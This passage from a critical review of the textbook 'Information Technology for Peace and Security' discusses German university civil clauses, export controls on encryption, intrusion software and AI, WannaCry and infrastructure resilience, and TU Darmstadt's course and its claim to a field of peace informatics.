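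Political pressure on civil clauses has grown since the book came out. In July 2025 the CDU group in Berlin's state parliament called for abolishing them as a brake on innovation (CDU-Fraktion Berlin, *Verteidigungsforschung in der Mitte der Gesellschaft verankern*, 2025). Bavaria had gone further and passed a law against them, and in March 2026 the state's constitutional court ruled that Bavaria may forbid them (Stemmler, *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*, 2026). According to Junge Welt's *Teilerfolg* (2026), the court struck down a provision that could have forced universities to work with the armed forces, partly because it violated academic freedom. A month later the German Rectors' Conference, which represents 272 universities, insisted that each university decide on its own contribution to security (HRK, *On security-related research and development at universities*, 2026).

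Several universities have since loosened their clauses. Paderborn's senate changed its wording on 8 July 2026. In its *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel*, the student parliament called the change abolition in all but name. Kassel, in the same state as Darmstadt, followed on 4 November. Before the vote, Hog (2026) reported in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* that Kassel's draft no longer explicitly excluded military research and instead encouraged researchers to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to be aware of how hard it is to separate civilian from military use. More than 80% of the students voting in a referendum had wanted to keep the old clause, and a staff initiative had collected 876 signatures, according to the teachers' union GEW Hessen.

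The Kassel dispute was about the same problem as question 4. Supporters of the change argued that the line between civilian and military had become too blurred to enforce. Stefan Stache, a union representative in the senate, answered in Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026) that civilian goods have always had military uses and that the purpose of the research is what matters. The drone example partly supports him. Purpose is fairly easy to establish from a contract and a publication agreement, but much harder to build into software. The staff initiative also wanted an elected ethics commission with binding decisions, which would have been stricter than Darmstadt's.

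A questionnaire from Universität Siegen (2026) contains nearly the same exceptions for protection, supply, intelligence and defence as Darmstadt's approach. Bremen's university adopted the oldest clause in 1986, and the state wrote it into law in 2015. *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) reports that the CDU and the liberal FDP announced on 3 December 2026 that they would challenge the clause in court, and that the Green science senator, who had proposed the 2015 law, now also wants it removed.

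### Regulating encryption, intrusion software and AI

University procedures apply before a product exists. Riebe and colleagues use three cases to show what states do afterwards.

Encryption was mainly a military technology after the Second World War, and the United States restricted its export. The restrictions became impractical once people needed encryption for the web. From 1992 the American government repeatedly adjusted the rules and exempted mass-market products. It also promoted key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of the key so that the police can decrypt messages. Developers and civil rights activists resisted in what became known as the crypto wars. Encryption remains on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among states on trade in weapons and dual-use goods.

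In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software to its export control list. The controls apply to the systems for building, delivering and operating such software. Security companies complained that the vague definition threatened their own testing tools, and members exempted some products, including debuggers. The EU introduced licences for these exports, and governments must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk of internal repression. Enforcement has been uneven. The chapter cites the German spyware FinFisher, which the Turkish government used in 2016 and 2017 although Germany had not approved its export.

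This account was already incomplete when the book appeared, because it leaves out the EU's revised Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which lets governments require a licence even for surveillance technology that is not on the control list.

The AI case is the most out of date. Riebe and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as a legal proposal from 2023, but the European Commission proposed it in 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and it became law in 2024. Riebe and colleagues also attribute duties such as adversarial testing and reporting on energy efficiency to "high-risk" systems, but the 2023 deal set those duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. High-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have separate rules. "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission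 gained these powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

The most serious omission for a book on peace and security is the EU AI Act's exemption for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could cover the rescue software from Darmstadt when a fire brigade uses it, but would not cover a version made only for an army. A lecturer can still teach the encryption case as written, but should replace the pages on AI.

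### What WannaCry teaches about infrastructure

The chapters on critical infrastructure discuss harm from the perspective of those who must withstand it. One example is WannaCry, self-spreading malware that encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. It used a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own operations until the exploit leaked. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

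A hospital that relies on a firewall has only one barrier against attack. Once WannaCry infected one machine inside, it could spread to every other machine with the same flaw. Defence in depth adds more barriers: prompt updates, separate networks for scanners and office computers, and backups that are not connected to either network. If three barriers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. This calculation doesn't hold if all three run on the same unpatched version of Windows, because they can then fail together.

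Designing for resilience goes further, because it means planning for attacks that succeed. In the outlook, Reuter and colleagues recommend dividing a system into largely independent parts that keep working while others are under attack. A resilient hospital could lose its appointment system and still operate on patients, using paper records if necessary. Reuter and colleagues also list obstacles: extra protection costs money, old equipment may not support it, and staff need a practised procedure for responding quickly. A hospital can't simply replace an expensive scanner whose software is out of date, for example.

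Dependencies spread the damage from an attack to organisations that were not attacked. When an attack forces a hospital to turn away ambulances, nearby hospitals fill up even if their own computers still work. Operators may not notice that others have come to rely on them, so they may never install the protection that a critical system needs. Moving to the cloud saves money but can make many operators dependent on the same provider. The chapter by Franken and Reuter also introduces the vulnerability paradox: the more reliable a service is, the less people prepare for its failure and the more harm a failure does.

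### Disinformation, activism and digital peace work

People usually cause harm on social media through what they publish, without breaking into a system. Kaufhold, Haunschild and Reuter organise their chapter around Galtung's idea of cultural violence, meaning the beliefs and images that make other violence seem acceptable. Their cases are fake news, online abuse and terrorist recruitment. Possible responses include moderation, laws, media education and software that detects harmful posts or automated accounts, though the makers of these accounts adapt to each new detection method. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether these measures contribute to peace, so the chapter is more useful as a survey of options than as a guide to what works.

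Besides Ukraine and Palestine, the activism chapter by Aal, Wulf and colleagues covers Syria, Republika Srpska and the FARC guerrillas in Colombia. It qualifies the optimistic view that social media favours protesters. A live stream can show the world what soldiers are doing, but governments have more money, often control the network and can use activists' posts for surveillance. Aal and colleagues expect this imbalance to grow, although activists are getting better at protecting themselves. They also want researchers to stop treating platforms as neutral, since the companies that run them decide which tools users get and how to respond to misinformation.

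Schirch's chapter is the most constructive of the three. It promotes peace engineering, the deliberate use of science and engineering to support peace, and reports on efforts to win public funding for it. Her examples also raise the dual-use problem again. A public map of reported attacks can help families choose a safe road, but it can also show an armed group where they are likely to go. Such a map would probably pass the Darmstadt checklist easily, because its purpose is civilian and no defence company is funding it. The designers would still have to decide how precise the locations should be and how soon to publish them.

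## Teaching a course from the book, and its claim to a new field

TU Darmstadt has offered a course with the same title as the book since the winter of 2018/19, a few months before the first edition came out. In the second edition's chapter on teaching, Reuter and colleagues describe the course in enough detail for a lecturer elsewhere to copy it. They also present it as part of a separate field, peace informatics, which is a much bigger claim and needs different evidence.

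### How the Darmstadt course works

The course runs in the winter semester. Lectures and exercises alternate weekly, at about three hours a week, and the lectures follow the parts of the book. The second edition has eight parts, but the lecturers combine the parts on infrastructure and AI into one lecture, so there are seven lectures.

| Lecture | Topic | Chapters in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
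| 1 | Introduction and fundamentals | 1–3 |
| 2 | Cyber conflicts and war | 4–6 |
| 3 | Cyber peace | 7–9 |
| 4 | Cyber arms control | 10–12 |
| 5 | Infrastructures and artificial intelligence | 13–17 |
| 6 | Computing in peace and conflict | 18–20 |
| 7 | Outlook | 21–22 |

Most of the lectures cover three chapters, or about 60 pages of reading, and the fifth covers five. This is a fast pace, since Reuter planned each chapter to fill one lecture. A lecturer whose students are new to both subjects could split the fifth lecture in two or drop a few chapters.

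Students of computer science, IT security and information systems take the course as an elective. Students from a master's programme in international studies and peace research, which TU Darmstadt runs with Goethe University Frankfurt, also take it. TU Darmstadt asks in its course description for winter 2021/22 for basic knowledge of only one relevant subject, such as IT security or peace and conflict research.

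The exercises involve no programming. In one, students use a real example to explain what the militarisation of cyberspace means and what risks it creates for society and international relations. In another, they compare the "walled fortress", which relies on a strong outer barrier, with defence in depth, and relate both to resilience. The civil clause checklist would also suit this kind of exercise.

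A group might answer the first task with the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which temporarily disabled servers. A computer science student can explain how a flood of requests overloads a server, and a peace studies student may point out that the suspected attackers were pro-Kremlin activists, not soldiers. The group then has to decide whether the case counts as militarisation. Reuter and colleagues want this kind of exchange, and report that students often choose questions from their own subject so they can act as the experts.

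Each exercise starts with a quiz on earlier material. When the lecturers taught in person, students mostly prepared their answers alone and then presented them. During the pandemic, groups worked online on new tasks for 60 to 80 minutes, and two groups then presented their results. The lecturers chose these two by lot at first and later gave priority to groups that had not yet presented. They also put the slides online with comments. Students were less willing to speak in the online lectures, so the lecturers added quizzes and questions to answer in the chat.

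The written exam has several tasks based on cases, which students must classify in the correct technical terms, referring to real events, agreements or technical methods. They can earn a bonus by presenting solutions to the class twice. They can also collect points by writing a review quiz or recording a talk on a topic outside the exam. Computer science students receive 6 ECTS credits, the European measure of study workload. Peace studies students receive 3 or 8, depending on whether they take the module's final exam.

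A weakness of this arrangement is that students can stay within their own subject in the exercises but not in the exam. A computer science student could earn the whole bonus by explaining attacks and then struggle with an exam question on arms control. A lecturer copying the course could require one of the two presentations to be on a topic from the other discipline.

### What the students thought of it

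Students rated the course well over its first four winters, from 2018/19 to 2021/22. On the German scale, where 1 is the best grade, their average grades were 1.67 to 1.89 for the lectures, 1.88 to 2.23 for the exercises, and 1.2 to 1.47 for the lecturer.

These grades come from 87 responses on the lectures and 98 on the exercises. Between 50 and 150 students attended the lectures. If that range holds for each winter, 200 to 600 people attended over the four years, and only about 15% to 44% of them filled in the lecture form.

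Students liked meeting the same material three times, in the book, the lecture and the exercise. Some said the content was clear even without a technical background. Computer science students often remarked that this was their first course without a "right or wrong". Reuter and colleagues see this as a sign of learning, but they admit that an introductory course usually left too little room to show that the social sciences also work systematically. Some of these students may therefore have left thinking that peace research is a matter of opinion.

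One student complained that it was "almost impossible to follow the lecture" without having read the book first. The book was compulsory from the start, according to Reuter, Riebe and colleagues (2022), in *Zur Schnittmenge von Informatik mit Friedens- und Sicherheitsforschung*, but computer science students are less used to set texts, especially English ones, and the lectures were in German. Peace studies students tended to cope better with the reading and with essay questions. The lecturers' remedy for the essays is to practise written argument in the exercises before the exam, but they offer no remedy for the language problem.

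Students also disagreed about the balance of subjects. Some wanted more technology and less politics, while another comment asked for "less cyber". Reuter and colleagues recommend staying at a middle level of abstraction. Computer scientists have little use for a grand theory of international relations, and peace researchers gain little from specialised technical detail, so the course applies more limited theories to actual cases. They also suggest inviting guest lecturers and leave deeper study to seminars and theses. This is sensible for an introduction, but it will probably never satisfy students who are interested in only one of the two subjects.

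The evaluation is only weak evidence that students learn much. The lecturers reported on their own course and measured students' opinions of it. They did not test students before and after the course, compare it with another course or publish exam results. They also gave no separate grades for each degree programme, so it is unclear whether computer scientists liked the course less than peace researchers did. The 2024 chapter repeats the figures from the 2022 German article, so it has no results for the new edition.

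### The course now, and use of the book elsewhere

By 2024 the lecturers had adapted the course to the second edition's new structure. How the course has run since then is less clear. The calendars on PEASEC's website for January and December 2026 list a lecture series on critical infrastructure but not this course. They may leave out regular classes, so the course has not necessarily stopped.

A related seminar did run in winter 2025/26. According to TU Darmstadt's description, students submit an outline, write a complete first draft and review one another's work. They then present their papers at a student conference and hand in a final version. PEASEC held *IMPOST26*, its conference for its seminar students, in February 2026. The conference focused on information operations and misinformation and had a track on "Peace Informatics and Technical Peace Research".

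There is little evidence that other universities teach from the book, apart from the joint programme with Frankfurt. Reuter and colleagues argue that a chair working mainly within one discipline could teach from it by adding outside experts, but they name no chair that has done this. Springer sells Reuter's 2019 edition as part of a German-language package of computer science and engineering e-books, so any library that buys the package has the book, even if no one there assigns it.

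### From IT peace research to peace informatics

In the 2019 edition, Reuter and his co-authors wrote that a new field had emerged, which they called IT peace research. Reuter was more cautious in his 2020 article "Towards IT Peace Research", which PEASEC's *Beitrag zur Entwicklung der IT-Friedensforschung* summarises. He wrote that research where the two disciplines meet was "not well established yet". He divided the field into empirical research on the role of IT in peace and security and technical research that designs new tools, and listed insecurity, actors, attribution and laws among its central challenges.

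PEASEC members were using the German name *Friedensinformatik* by 2021, and they called it a subject area in the 2022 article on teaching. The English equivalent, peace informatics, became the title of Chapter 2 in the 2024 edition.

Two projects show what the definition covers. The first belongs to its empirical half. *Informatik für den Frieden* (Reuter, Franken and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of how vulnerable states are to failures of undersea internet cables, which happen about 150 times a year. Coastal and island states depend heavily on these cables, and the researchers found that economic decisions can affect a state's vulnerability.

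The other project, ExTRUST, belongs to the technical half. It lets states compare their stocks of exploits without showing them to each other. Suppose one state has 40 exploits, its rival has 30, and five are the same. The system identifies only those five and keeps the rest secret. Since both states already know the five, they can report the flaws for repair without giving each other a new weapon, and the repairs make the software safer for everyone. A political scientist could have proposed the exchange, but doing it without disclosure required computer science.

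The field's boundaries are less settled than its definition. The same 2024 article lists peace informatics under the first of PEASEC's three research themes, along with cyber war, arms control and dual-use. Fake news and social media in conflicts come under a second theme, crisis informatics and information warfare. The textbook includes both subjects, so a student who learned the term from the book would expect peace informatics to cover more than it does in PEASEC's list.

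### The same name in Leiden

Leiden University used the English name before PEASEC did, founding a Peace Informatics Lab in The Hague in 2013, six years before Reuter's first edition. According to Leiden University's *Big Data in development and humanitarian aid*, the lab combined data science, political science and design thinking. Ulrich Mans, one of its founders, wanted to know how large new sources of data could help UN organisations, the International Criminal Court or a charity working on poverty in Mali. The lab helped organise an expert meeting on uses such as fighting Ebola with mobile phone data and mapping earthquake damage from satellite images, and on who should control such data.

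The lab was also active outside the university. At a UN panel, Mans called for more data from civic organisations to complement what authorities and companies collect (Leiden University, 2014). Leiden University (2015) advertised a summer school called Big Data for Peace. Development Gateway's *Peace in Numbers* describes working groups in The Hague with practitioners, policymakers and academics. In *Peace Informatics Lab*, Landl (2017) reposted the lab's description of itself as building data-driven methods to support peace processes.

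Leiden and Darmstadt used the name for different work. The Leiden lab started with people trying to end a conflict or deliver aid, and asked which data would help them. PEASEC, in Darmstadt, has concentrated more on the dangers of computing, such as military hacking, and on ways to limit them. Schirch's chapter is the closest in the textbook to the Leiden lab's work.

Similar work also goes on under other names, so a student searching only for "peace informatics" could easily miss it. *PeaceTech* (Firchow and Martin-Shields, 2017) introduced a journal issue on technology in peacebuilding two years before Reuter's book. The issue's contributors questioned the assumption that technology brings more people into peace processes. NYU-CIC's *Data for Peace* describes a programme at New York University that held a conference in Stockholm in June 2026 with Uppsala University's peace research department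 and the organisation AI for Peace. Liiv, Verhulst and colleagues also use the title *Data for Peace* for their article on how new data and technology can support peace.

### How much of the field exists outside PEASEC

German computer scientists had also worked on war and peace for decades. When FIfF turned 40 in 2024, Reuter and colleagues credited it with starting important debates. Two of its founders, Bernhardt and Ruhmann, wrote a chapter of more than 100 pages on computer science for the 2017 textbook on technical peace research.

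This makes some of the advertising for the book hard to accept. The bookseller Schweitzer says Reuter's first edition breaks "new ground in a largely unexplored field of study". PEASEC's *Informationstechnologie im Kontext von Frieden und Sicherheit* makes the more reasonable claim that the book paves the way for research between the two disciplines. FIfF is an association that campaigns and informs the public, whereas PEASEC has put the subject into a computer science department, with a professor, doctoral students and a course that counts towards a degree.

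The reviews are favourable but are of limited help in judging the book's influence. Marion Birch, an honorary lecturer at University College London's Institute for Global Health, reviewed the first edition in *Medicine, Conflict and Survival* in 2020. In the passage quoted in PEASEC's *Rezension zum Lehrbuch ‚Information Technology for Peace and Security‘*, Birch recommends it "definitely", both as a textbook and for readers who are not learning about IT. Birch co-edits the journal and did not contribute to the book. This is useful evidence that people outside computing can read it, but PEASEC and the publisher naturally chose to quote praise, and a global health lecturer is not the obvious person to judge the technical chapters.

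FIfF's magazine also reviewed the book in its fourth issue of 2019 (Reuter, 2020, *Rezension zu Information Technology for Peace and Security in FIfF-Kommunkation erschienen*). That review is less independent, because Reuter's early list of authors shows two affiliated with FIfF, Bernhardt and Ruhmann.

A field needs people who take up its questions without belonging to the group that named it. The chair, the course and the student conference all belong to PEASEC, which reserves the conference for students in its own seminars. The second edition appeared in the Springer series *Technology, Peace and Security*, which gives such research an outlet, but one group could fill a series by itself. The book's author list is better evidence of outside participation, since half the chapters in the second edition have no author from PEASEC. However, most of these outside contributors were already specialists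 in subjects such as privacy, arms control or peacebuilding, and they may not see themselves as working in peace informatics.

Technical peace research exists beyond Darmstadt, but the field is small. In *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (2020), Reuter, Altmann and colleagues report that 100 scientists from Germany and abroad met in Darmstadt in September 2019 to discuss it. At the time, only Darmstadt and Hamburg had full professorships in the field, and Aachen had a junior one. The German Science Council, which advises the government on research, had warned of a serious loss of expertise and recommended more senior posts.

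Peace informatics therefore looks more like one chair's research programme than an established field. Reuter's book made a real contribution by giving existing work a common introduction and a place in the curriculum, but the name still depends heavily on PEASEC. If the next professor in Darmstadt had other interests, research on cyber arms control and digital peacebuilding would continue elsewhere, quite possibly under a different name.
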